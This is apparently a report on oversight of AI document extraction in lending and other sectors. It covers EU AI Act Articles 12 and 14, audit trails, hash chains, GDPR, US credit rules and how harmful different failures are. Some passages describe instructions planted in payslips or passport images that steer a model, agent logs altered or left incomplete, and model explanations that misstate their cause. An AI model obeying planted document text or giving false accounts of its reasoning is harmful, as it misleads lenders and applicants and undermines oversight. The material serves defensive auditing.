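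### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Commission's text, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires the system to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not prevent that bias, and the article doesn't require a lender to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered their own.

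Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't require a second reviewer for a loan application.

The article also doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A lender that gave its staff ten seconds for each payslip would have trouble calling the oversight effective, but the article doesn't specify how many seconds would be enough.

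## Audit trails and the correction of bad records

Some wrong values get past both validation and human review. When a lender discovers one, perhaps because a borrower has stopped repaying, it has to find out where the value came from and what it affected. It can do this only if it kept the evidence when it processed the document.

### The evidence behind one income

Suppose the applicant's payslip shows net pay of 3,400 for this month and 4,300 for last month. The database lists the income as 4,300, and the lender has approved the loan. The invented entries in the table show the evidence an investigator would need.

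| Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original file | `payslip.pdf`, uploaded on 4 March at 10:02 from the applicant's login, hash `7b41…c8` |
| Parser output | "Net pay: this month 4,300, last month 3,400", from parser version 5.1 |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, prompt version 14, schema version 6 |
| Raw model output | `{"employer": "Northgate Foods", "pay_date": "2026-02-27", "income": 4300}` |
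| Source location | Page 1, net pay row |
| Validation results | Passed the checks on type and range |
| Reviewer action | None |
| Database transaction | Number 88213, account `extract_writer`, income for case 5107 set to 4,300 |
| Decision | Approved at 10:03 with a ratio of 34.9%, under version 9 of the lending rule |

A hash is a short value that software calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes, so a hash that matches the one recorded at upload shows that the investigator has the file the applicant uploaded. The lender must also keep the file itself, because nobody can rebuild a payslip from its hash.

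In this case, the parser swapped the two months, so the error arose before the model read anything. Other combinations point to other faults.

| Page | Parser output | Raw model output | Database | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 4,300 | 4,300 | 4,300 | The parser, or a file built to mislead it |
| 3,400 | 3,400 | 4,300 | 4,300 | The model, or an instruction planted in the document |
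| 3,400 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 4,300 | A reviewer or program that changed the value later |
| 4,300 | 4,300 | 4,300 | 4,300 | The employer, who can say whether the payslip is genuine |

A lender that keeps only the stored 4,300 can't tell these cases apart. It may also need a separate tool to record source locations.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Someone with access to the log could alter it. For example, a dishonest reviewer who raised an income from 3,400 to 4,300 might edit the log so that the model appears to have returned 4,300. A hash chain makes such edits detectable because each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

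The technique is older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, applies it with a standard hash function called SHA-256:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, contents of entry *n*)

A simpler calculation shows the effect. Each new entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the number in the new entry, and dividing by 97. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as 0.

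| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model's output | 3,400 | 5 | 4,300 | 32 |
| 2. Income set by the reviewer | 4,300 | 82 | 4,300 | 61 |
| 3. Loan approved | 10,000 | 53 | 10,000 | 37 |

If the reviewer edits the first entry and leaves the hashes alone, a program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The reviewer could replace all three hashes to make the chain consistent again, but the latest hash would then be 37 instead of 53. Anyone with a trusted copy of the original hash would know the log had changed.

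This toy version has only 97 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find another entry with the same hash. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

The lender must keep the copy of the latest hash where the reviewer can't change it, such as in a public log or storage that blocks edits. If the lender controls both the log and the copy, outsiders still have to trust the lender, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains. If the lender sends out the latest hash only once a day, an insider can also rewrite that day's entries before the hash goes out.

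### Logs that are false from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including false entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the program that runs a coding agent leave a reply out of its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28.

Logs can also have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, failed to record some of the model's requests in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

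Careful reading doesn't reliably expose these problems. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and had three people read each log. At least two of the three readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones.

Comparing the agent's log with a second record worked much better. The researchers used a separate program to record the messages between the agent's software and the model. On one set of runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

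These were coding tasks, but a lender could make a similar comparison. Its web server records uploads and its database records writes, both independently of the extraction software. If the web server recorded 1,003 uploads and the extraction log lists only 1,000, the lender needs to find out what happened to the other three documents.

Separate records can also show whether someone had authority to make a decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails. An agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm", but the server that grants permissions has no matching approval, so the email broke the policy. A log entry reading "override confirmed by manager" would also need a matching approval in the lender's own permission records.

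Zhao recommends fixing the terms of a claim before anyone checks it. Suppose a lender claims that a manager approved every loan above the 40% limit in March. The lender should name the policy version, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records. If the approval log is complete, one loan above the limit with no recorded approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the lender needs evidence covering every such loan. If it has lost one afternoon's approvals, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim is true.

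### The document behind the software account

In the loan example, the database records the account name `extract_writer`. That account writes every applicant's income, so its name doesn't show which document supplied the value. In the passport experiment, a log of accounts and commands would have identified the agent but not the customer whose passport image steered it.

The lender can avoid this by storing the document's hash, the case number and the applicant's login session with every write. Ordinary code, not the model, should add these details.

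This works well if the model reads one document per session. If an agent reads twelve documents before it changes a record, the log can show that it read all twelve but not which one caused the change. The lender also has to log what the agent reads, including stored text, since an instruction copied into a comments field in March may not affect a write until June.

Existing rules may not specify what an audit trail should record when software makes a change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities dealers that rely on an audit trail to log every change to a record. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the trail must also identify, "if applicable", the individual who made the change.

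### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the model seems to be at fault, an investigator might rerun it on the same payslip to see whether it returns the same income. The answer often varies between runs even with the model's temperature set to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at each step.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a test on 50 court judgments. Two runs of the same model, at zero temperature and with a fixed random seed, agreed on the legal issues with an F1 score of 78.3%. Two human experts agreed more closely, with a score of 88.1%. Copying an income from a clearly printed payslip takes far less interpretation than identifying a legal issue, so reruns on payslips should agree more closely.

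Much of the variation appears to come from providers processing many customers' requests together in batches. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model outputs, and that token affects everything the model writes afterwards.

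*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model on a local computer gave identical output when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. For models that a provider runs, the paper recommends storing the original output. An investigator can start from that output and repeat the later steps exactly, including the validation checks and the debt-to-income calculation.

Reruns can still help an investigator estimate how often an error occurs, but the original run may have returned 4,300 even if ten reruns all return 3,400. Matching results may also be wrong, because a model can misread the same smudge in the same way every time.

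### Why the model's explanation isn't proof

An investigator could ask the model why it returned 4,300, and the answer might be that it had read the net pay row. The model generates this answer afterward, so it is not a record of the calculation that produced the number. The answer may be right, but it could also be a plausible reason for a value that had another cause, and a planted instruction could even dictate it.

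Models also misquote their evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote the passages that supported their answers about agents' logs. A program couldn't find 4%, 7% or 15% of the quotations in the material, depending on the model. A lender can search the payslip for a quoted passage in the same way, but a match shows only that the passage is on the page, not that it led the model to its answer.

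An investigator who suspects that one line of text is a planted instruction can get stronger evidence by running the extraction with and without that line. For example, if the model returns 4,300 in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 runs without it, the line is probably the cause.

### Finding every affected record

The parser in the loan example may have swapped the months on other payslips. Suppose the lender installed version 5.1 on 1 March and discovers the fault on 20 March, after processing 5,000 applications. Tests show that the fault affects only one employer's payslips.

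The audit trail identifies 60 applications with both that parser version and that employer. At 48 seconds per field, the average from the emissions experiment, staff can recheck the 60 incomes in 48 minutes. If the trail didn't record the parser version and employer, they might have to recheck all 5,000, which would take about 67 hours.

| Result of the recheck | Applications |
|---|---|
| Pay was the same in both months, so the income is correct | 20 |
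| The income is wrong, but the decision stays the same | 27 |
| An approval should have been a refusal | 9 |
| A refusal should have been an approval | 4 |

The lender should first stop using the faulty parser and block new decisions that rely on the 60 incomes. It then has to trace where each wrong income figure went. The figure may have affected a credit limit as well as the original decision, and the lender may have sent it to a credit reference agency or to a company that bought the loan. If every calculated value is linked to its inputs, the lender can find the affected values in its own database. To find copies elsewhere, it also needs a log of what it sent.

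A lender tracing an attack can search by hash for exact copies of a malicious payslip, but an applicant who changes one character produces a file with a different hash. The lender should therefore also search its stored parser output for the planted wording.

### Correcting values and decisions

Restoring an old database backup would remove the wrong incomes but also undo every legitimate change made since. It is safer to add a corrected value and keep the old one, as in this example for the fictional applicant.

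| Date recorded | Income | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 4,300 | Payslip, read by software | Replaced on 20 March |
| 20 March | 3,400 | Same payslip, read by staff | Matches document |

The lender can then see both the correct income and the one it relied on when it approved the loan. It should recalculate the ratio using the lending rule in force on 4 March. If it used a newer rule, it couldn't tell whether a different result came from the correction or the rule change.

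If someone overwrote a correct value, the lender can restore it. If the value was wrong from the start, someone has to extract it again, ideally without seeing the earlier entry.

Correcting the database doesn't undo the decisions. The lender can reopen the four refusals, but it may already have paid out the nine loans, and those borrowers may have done nothing wrong. It should tell the four refused applicants about the error, since they may not know it was the reason they were refused. It should also send a correction to everyone who received a wrong income figure. Any duty to notify a regulator depends on the sector and the type of decision.

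### Keeping evidence while deleting personal data

A complete audit trail contains several copies of the applicant's personal data, because the original file, the parser output and the model's output may all include a name and an income. These copies are useful to investigators but would also be useful to a thief, and privacy laws, such as the EU's, limit how long an organisation may keep them. If the audit trail uses a hash chain, deleting an entry to comply with these laws would break the chain.

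*aiAuthZ* partly solves this problem. Its log stores sensitive content encrypted, while the hash chain covers the decision and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, a program clears the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion, and the chain still passes verification. A lender using this design could prove that it had approved the loan but could no longer check whether the payslip had shown 3,400 or 4,300.

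A hash can also reveal a short value. If an income is a whole number from 0 to 50,000, anyone who has its hash can calculate the hashes of all 50,001 possible incomes and find the match. The lender can prevent this by combining the income with a long, secret random number before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the payslip.

The lender should keep the payslip for as long as somebody might reasonably dispute the decision. A shorter period protects privacy better but may leave a wrongly refused applicant with no evidence.

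### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I. A system in use before the relevant date comes under the rule only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

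Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it doesn't mention source files, parser output, prompt versions or individual fields. It also doesn't specify whether a separate extraction tool that supplies figures to a credit assessment system counts as part of that system.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues against a narrow reading of Article 12. It holds that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from poor oversight or unclear roles. On this view, the log should also record the reviewer's actions.

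### American drug records

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records in drug regulation. The eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete a record. A change must not obscure earlier information, so a company can't simply overwrite a wrong value. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record, and its systems must check that anyone altering a record is authorised to do so.

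Suppose a model extracts a patient's blood pressure from a clinic letter and an employee accepts it for a drug trial's database. The section doesn't say whether the model's extraction counts as an operator's action. If the trail records only the employee's click, a later reader may think the employee read the letter. The section also doesn't mention prompts, raw model output or source locations.

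It does require companies to validate their systems for accuracy and "consistent intended performance", though it sets no maximum error rate. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a paper on AI in finance, claims that regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical output. Neither this section nor Article 12 states such a requirement.

### American credit applications

Regulation B, a US fair lending rule, comes closest to the loan example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. The lender must also keep any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, unless it returned that information at the applicant's request.

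The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.12*, makes an exception that matters for field extraction. If a lender enters facts from a written application into a computer and bases its decision only on those facts, it may keep just those facts instead of the complete application. This was the wording on 12 July 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* incorporates amendments that took effect on 21 July.

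The exception refers to a written application and doesn't mention payslips, which may instead fall under the general duty to keep information used in the evaluation. But if an applicant writes an income of 3,400 on the application form and the software enters 4,300, the exception appears to let the lender keep only the 4,300. An investigator could then confirm that the lender applied its rule correctly to the stored income but couldn't discover that the income was wrong.

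## Which failures matter most in finance, health care, hiring and government

A misread income can cost a lender money, but an allergy left out of a patient's record can kill the patient. An organisation that cannot check every field thoroughly therefore has to decide which fields need the most protection.

### Five tests for comparing failures

How much a failure matters depends first on who gains from the wrong value, because someone who gains may cause the error on purpose and repeat it. It also depends on how much harm one wrong decision does, how likely someone is to notice in time, how many cases one flaw can affect, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

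The table ranks seven failures, starting with the most serious. The order is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Failure | Who gains | Harm in one case | Timely detection | Cases one flaw can affect | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital record omits an allergy or multiplies a dose | Usually nobody | Injury or death | Possible if the patient or pharmacist checks | Every patient whose records use the same form | Often not |
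| A company pays an invoice into a fraudster's account | The fraudster | The whole payment | Unlikely | Every later payment to that supplier | Rarely, once the money has moved |
| A bank misses a sanctions match | The listed person | Money for a banned purpose, and penalties for the bank | Unlikely | Every name missing from the bank's list | No |
| An agency wrongly refuses a benefit | Usually nobody | Lost rent or food money | Likely, but often slow | Thousands of claimants | The payment, but not an eviction |
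| A lender approves a loan on a false income | The applicant, and sometimes a broker | A bad debt | Unlikely before missed payments | Every applicant who copies the method | Partly |
| An employer ranks applicants on wrong résumé data | A dishonest applicant | A lost job opportunity | Unlikely | Every résumé with a similar layout | Rarely |
| An insurer overpays a claim | The claimant | Part of the claim | Possible | Every claimant who copies the method | Partly |

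This ranking gives the most weight to severe, irreversible harm. A ranking that gave more weight to the number of people affected might put benefits first.

There is too little incident data to settle which failures matter most. The Veterans Affairs contracts are a documented case of extraction errors in government, and AUSTRAC's 2026 findings concern false income information in Australian mortgages, but neither provides an error rate for AI extraction. For allergies, supplier payments and sanctions, the ranking is based on how the work is done, not on incident counts. Such counts would also be biased toward refused claims, because refused claimants may complain while successful forgers won't report themselves.

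### Lending and identity checks

In the loan example, the software could also misread an income of 4,300 as 3,400, and the lender would then refuse an applicant who qualifies.

Suppose the lender earns 600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 6,000 on one that the borrower doesn't. Applicants above the debt limit have a 25% chance of not repaying, compared with 3% for those below it.

| Mistake | Calculation | Average cost to the lender |
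|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval | 25% × 6,000 − 75% × 600 | 1,050 |
| Wrongful refusal | 97% × 600 − 3% × 6,000 | 402 |

On these invented figures, the lender would accept two wrongful refusals to prevent one wrongful approval. The calculation leaves out the harm to refused applicants, who may lose a house to another buyer, and to approved borrowers whose real income can't support the debt. A lender that bases its checks only on its own losses will therefore tend to tolerate too many wrongful refusals.

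A shared weakness could affect several lenders at once. The vendor SprintHive claims in a paid article on TechCentral that every leading AI model it tested misclassified the same transaction on a real South African bank statement. SprintHive also trained models on particular banks' statements. Their scores improved at first, but they failed when the banks changed their layouts. Such a change could affect all of a bank's customers in the same week.

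SprintHive's article is weak evidence of how often lenders have the problem, because the company sells an alternative and the article gives no error rates. The company also reports that each statement takes an average of 8.5 minutes and costs R29 to R219. At 65,000 statements a month, the monthly cost would be about R1.9 million to R14.2 million. Few lenders would want to run a second model on every statement at those prices.

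If an identity check wrongly accepts a document, a criminal can open an account in someone else's name, and the victim may find out only when a debt collector writes. A wrongful rejection usually just delays an honest customer, but someone whose type of passport the software always misreads may be unable to open an account at all.

Bulatov argues that identity checks attract attackers because the software accepts files from strangers while holding sensitive customer data. He works for an OCR vendor, but his reasoning is sound. In the passport experiment, a laboratory demonstration by another vendor, one uploaded image exposed other customers' records. Such a leak is more serious than accepting one false identity because the bank can't make the data secret again.

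### Missed and false sanctions matches

Banks check customers' names against official sanctions lists. A misread name can hide a real match, although most screening software allows for small spelling differences. A misread birth date can do as much damage if it leads an employee to dismiss a correct alert.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, 10 of whom are on a sanctions list. Its software flags 9 of the 10, along with 1% of the other customers.

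| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct, so staff get used to dismissing them. The bank could loosen the matching to catch the tenth person, but it might then have thousands more alerts to check.

A false match can block an innocent customer's salary or rent payment. The customer will usually complain, and a passport may resolve the case, but the bank can't always undo the effects of a late payment. When the bank misses a true match, nobody complains, so the listed person keeps using the account, and money that has left it may be impossible to recover. American sanctions law also allows civil penalties against a bank that didn't know it was dealing with a listed person.

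A truncated screening list is worse than a misread customer record because every check will miss all the names left off the list. A bank can avoid this by loading the official data file instead of extracting names from a PDF, then checking that the number of entries loaded matches the number in the file.

To detect money laundering, a bank may compare the money entering an account with the customer's stated income, which software has extracted from their documents. If a customer earning 3,000 a month submits a forged payslip for 12,000, deposits of 10,000 may no longer trigger an alert. The false income weakens every later check that uses it. Conversely, if software misreads an honest customer's income of 9,000 as 900, their salary deposits can look suspicious.

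### Supplier payments and insurance claims

A fraudster can copy a real supplier's invoice and replace the bank account number. The software then extracts the new number correctly. International account numbers contain check digits, but a fraudster's working account has valid ones too.

Suppose the company pays this supplier 20,000 a month. If the software treats the invoice as a change of bank details, every later payment goes to the fraudster until the real supplier complains. After two months, the company has lost 40,000 and still owes the supplier the same amount. This failure ranks above a false loan application because the gain is large, detection is late and the money moves quickly. A loan applicant at least has to borrow in some name, and the lender can pursue the debt.

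Software may extract a supplier's bank account number from an invoice to compare it with the stored one, but it should never change the stored one. An employee who wants to change it should first call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

Insurance claims usually involve smaller amounts, and an insurer can inspect the damage. The insurer might still miss that a claimant changed a repair bill from 1,400 to 1,700. If 1,000 claimants did this, the insurer would lose 300,000, though no single claim would look serious.

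Errors against claimants can do more harm. If the software misreads the date of an accident as a day before the policy began, the insurer may reject a valid claim. A later payment may not make up for delayed medical treatment the way it can for a delayed car repair.

### Medication and allergy fields

A blank allergy field is unusually dangerous because it may mean either that the patient has no allergies or that the software missed the page listing them. A doctor who takes it to mean "no allergies" may prescribe penicillin to someone it could kill.

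The hospital can limit the field to three values: "allergy listed", "document states none" and "not stated". The software should choose "document states none" only when it can point to that statement on the page. It also shouldn't delete an existing allergy just because a newer letter doesn't mention it.

Omitting an allergy from a patient's record is more dangerous than adding a false one, because the patient may be given the drug and have a fatal reaction within minutes. A false penicillin allergy is still harmful, since it may lead a doctor to choose a less suitable antibiotic and may remain in the record for years. For doses, whether an overstatement or an understatement is more dangerous depends on the medicine. Reading 1.0 mg as 10 mg multiplies the dose by ten, while reading 10 mg as 1.0 mg may leave a serious illness untreated.

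Few people gain from such errors, except those seeking more of an addictive drug. This makes attacks less likely than in lending but doesn't reduce the risk of accidents. A pharmacist, nurse or patient may catch the mistake, but only if they have information that didn't come from the same extracted field. Asking the patient about allergies before treatment is therefore a better check than rereading the screen.

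### Résumé screening

The hireEZ study found that some applicants list skills in hidden text in their résumés. An employer can catch some false claims by interviewing the applicant or contacting a university. These checks don't help the honest applicant who lost the interview place, because the employer never meets them.

If extraction software misses a nursing licence in the second column of a résumé, the employer may automatically reject a qualified nurse. The same flaw can affect every applicant whose résumé uses that layout. By the time someone discovers the error, the employer has probably filled the job.

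Hiring ranks below benefits because most rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. It would rank higher if many employers used the same screening service, since one misreading could then hurt an applicant's chances with all of them.

### Benefits and procurement

People who apply for benefits often have no savings to live on while they appeal. An agency that misreads a weekly income as a daily one may refuse them, and a later payment won't reverse an eviction. Because agencies process many identical forms, one bad template can affect thousands of people.

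A wrongful approval can also hurt an honest claimant. If an agency discovers months later that its software overstated the claimant's rent, it may demand repayment of money the claimant has already spent. Agencies should therefore count overpayments as a possible harm to claimants as well as to taxpayers.

In procurement, a bidder gains if the software overstates the bidder's experience or omits a condition from the offer. Losing bidders have lawyers and a reason to challenge the result, so these errors are more likely to be detected than errors in benefits decisions. Errors in decisions to cancel contracts can be harder to catch. In the Veterans Affairs case, a supplier could lose a contract because of a field it had never seen.

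### Which uses the EU AI Act classes as high-risk

The EU AI Act doesn't rank uses in the same order. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which carry duties such as the human oversight required by Article 14. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the European Commission would apply the list to particular systems.

| Use | Classification in the draft |
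|---|---|
| Evaluating a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting forged income statements in credit applications, as the main purpose | Outside the credit category |
| Money-laundering checks | Outside, unless the system also evaluates creditworthiness |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance | High-risk |
| Car or home insurance | Outside |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk |
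| Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits | High-risk |
| Flagging benefit applications for possible fraud | High-risk |
| Assessing the creditworthiness of companies only | Outside |

The high-risk rules may not cover a forgery detector at a bank, but they do cover an identical one at a benefits agency, because a flag there can delay or stop a payment that someone needs to live on.

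Annex III doesn't cover some of the most serious failures in the earlier ranking. It omits supplier payments and the copying of allergies into a hospital record, although medical software can fall under the Act's separate rules for regulated products. An organisation therefore can't judge danger by legal class alone.

The draft is not binding. As the European Commission acknowledges, only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

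### The exception for narrow procedural tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. One ground is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which closely matches field extraction.

The exemption doesn't cover all extraction. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly and to assess connected AI systems as a whole. If an exempt module and another AI system together materially influence a decision about a person, the exemption no longer applies. A preparatory module can keep the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case.

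If one model extracts a loan applicant's income and another uses it to calculate a credit score, the lender should treat the combination as high-risk, even though the first model only copies a number.

The case is less clear if ordinary code applies a fixed 40% debt limit. Such a simple rule may not count as AI under the Act. The extraction system would then be the only AI system involved, while the draft's paragraph on combined systems refers to several. But the extracted income determines the result, so it is hard to argue that the extraction has no material influence. Since the exception is supposed to be narrow, it is safer to assume that the lender's extraction system is high-risk.

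Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a system either. The draft treats human involvement only as evidence that the AI's task is procedural or preparatory. One of its examples is a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission would exempt this system because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. But a summary can leave out a diagnosis, and an official who trusts it may not know which page to read. The exemption is reasonable only if officials have time to open the reports and do so.

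### When extraction becomes profiling

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability.

A model that copies an income of 3,400 isn't evaluating the applicant. But if a developer adds a field for labelling the applicant's finances "stable" or "unstable", the model has to make a judgement, and the system would probably lose the exemption, which would change its legal class.

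The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system and must also register the system in an EU database. The EU's 2026 amendments reduced the information needed for registration but kept both duties. Authorities can ask for this documentation and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

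The 2 December 2027 start date applies to logging and to the other high-risk duties for Annex III uses. Under the grace period for existing systems, a supplier that lawfully sells one copy before that date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A bank might therefore install an extraction product in 2029 that is exempt from these duties because the supplier first sold it before the 2027 deadline.

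Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant design change and end the grace period, because the new model may make different errors.

### Accuracy under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account why it uses the data. Article 16 gives people the right to demand a correction.

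A lender that records an income of 3,400 for someone who earns 4,300 has to correct the figure, even if the software copied it correctly from an outdated document. If a payslip is forged, the record "Income: 4,300" is false, but "payslip submitted on 4 March shows 4,300" is still true. Labelling the income as claimed therefore makes the record more accurate as well as safer.

The duty to take reasonable steps gives a lender good reason to check the income it uses to decide a mortgage application more carefully than a job title it never uses. The duty doesn't guarantee that every value is correct.

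### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies only to decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects.

The CJEU considered these conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank used that score to decide on a loan. SCHUFA could argue that only the bank made a decision.

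The court disagreed. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they haven't objected. The law allows exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract, but a person subject to a decision under either of these can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the result.

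An extracted income is copied from a payslip, whereas SCHUFA's score is a prediction, so the judgment doesn't establish that a company extracting payslips makes a credit decision. But a lender that automatically refuses anyone whose ratio is above 40% makes such a decision itself. If a refused applicant asks for human intervention, the employee should open the payslip, because recalculating the ratio from the stored income would repeat any extraction error.

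The rules may change. The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. The text was an early draft from the Council, where member states negotiate, not a final decision.

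### What American bank guidance leaves out

American bank regulators use the term "model risk" for the harm a bank may suffer from a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The new guidance, summarised by the national bank regulator, the OCC, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers testing, monitoring and products from outside vendors.

It does not cover generative or agentic AI, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing, so a language model that extracts incomes from payslips is excluded. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it may not cover a bare 40% limit, though it would cover a statistical credit score.

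A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely when it tests its credit score and still have no guidance on the software that supplies the income figure. Even good testing of the score would not correct a false income figure.

The guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it creates no enforceable requirements. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance. They planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

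In the meantime, supervisors can still criticise banks for poor risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law, according to KPMG, a consulting firm. Misreading incomes on a large scale could lead to both.

### American duties to refused applicants

Regulation B requires a lender to tell an applicant about a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

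The notice may still not reveal an extraction error. An applicant whose income the software misread may receive the reason "income insufficient" and assume the lender has a strict limit. The regulation doesn't generally require the lender to state the income it used. Adding "we recorded your monthly income as 3,400" would take almost no effort and let the applicant spot the mistake.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the information comes from a consumer report, such as a credit or background report. Section 607(b) requires the agency that prepares the report to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". Section 615(a) requires a lender that refuses someone because of a report to name the agency and explain the person's right to dispute the information. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

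Employers and lenders that extract facts from an applicant's own documents don't usually create a consumer report by doing so, and the applicant may therefore have no right under this Act to see the extracted fields. This is a weakness in the protection, since these organisations can make the same mistakes as a reporting agency.

### Correcting an American medical record

Section 164.526 of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a US health privacy regulation, lets patients ask a hospital covered by the rule to amend their records. The hospital generally has 60 days to act and can extend this once by 30 days. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete.

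If the hospital accepts the request, it must make reasonable efforts to inform people who may rely on the wrong information in ways that harm the patient. If the error concerns an allergy, these people might include staff at another hospital that received the record. This requirement suits extraction errors well because correcting only the first database would leave the error in every copy.

The rule lets the patient correct the record, but sixty days is too long to wait for a patient who needs an antibiotic today. The hospital still needs a faster process for errors that could cause immediate harm.

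### When a supplier performs the extraction

If a bank refuses a loan because a supplier's extraction software misread the applicant's income, it can't answer the applicant by blaming the supplier. Regulation B requires the lender to give accurate reasons for its decision, wherever the figures came from. Freddie Mac similarly holds lenders responsible for payslip data that a vendor has digitised.

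Under the GDPR, the bank is normally the controller, because it decides why and how to use the applicant's data. A supplier that only follows the bank's instructions is a processor. The bank remains responsible for the accuracy of the data and must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. A supplier that uses the payslips for its own purposes, such as building a credit database, becomes a controller for that use.

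The supplier may have duties of its own, for example when it returns a score on which the lender strongly relies, as the SCHUFA judgment shows. A supplier that returns only the applicant's income is less likely to have these duties than one that returns "likely to repay".

Under the AI Act, whether a document reader counts as high-risk depends largely on how the supplier presents it. The European Commission would not accept an exclusion of high-risk uses in the terms of service if the supplier's examples or advertising promote those uses. A document reader sold for all purposes may also count as high-risk if the supplier doesn't consistently exclude such uses.

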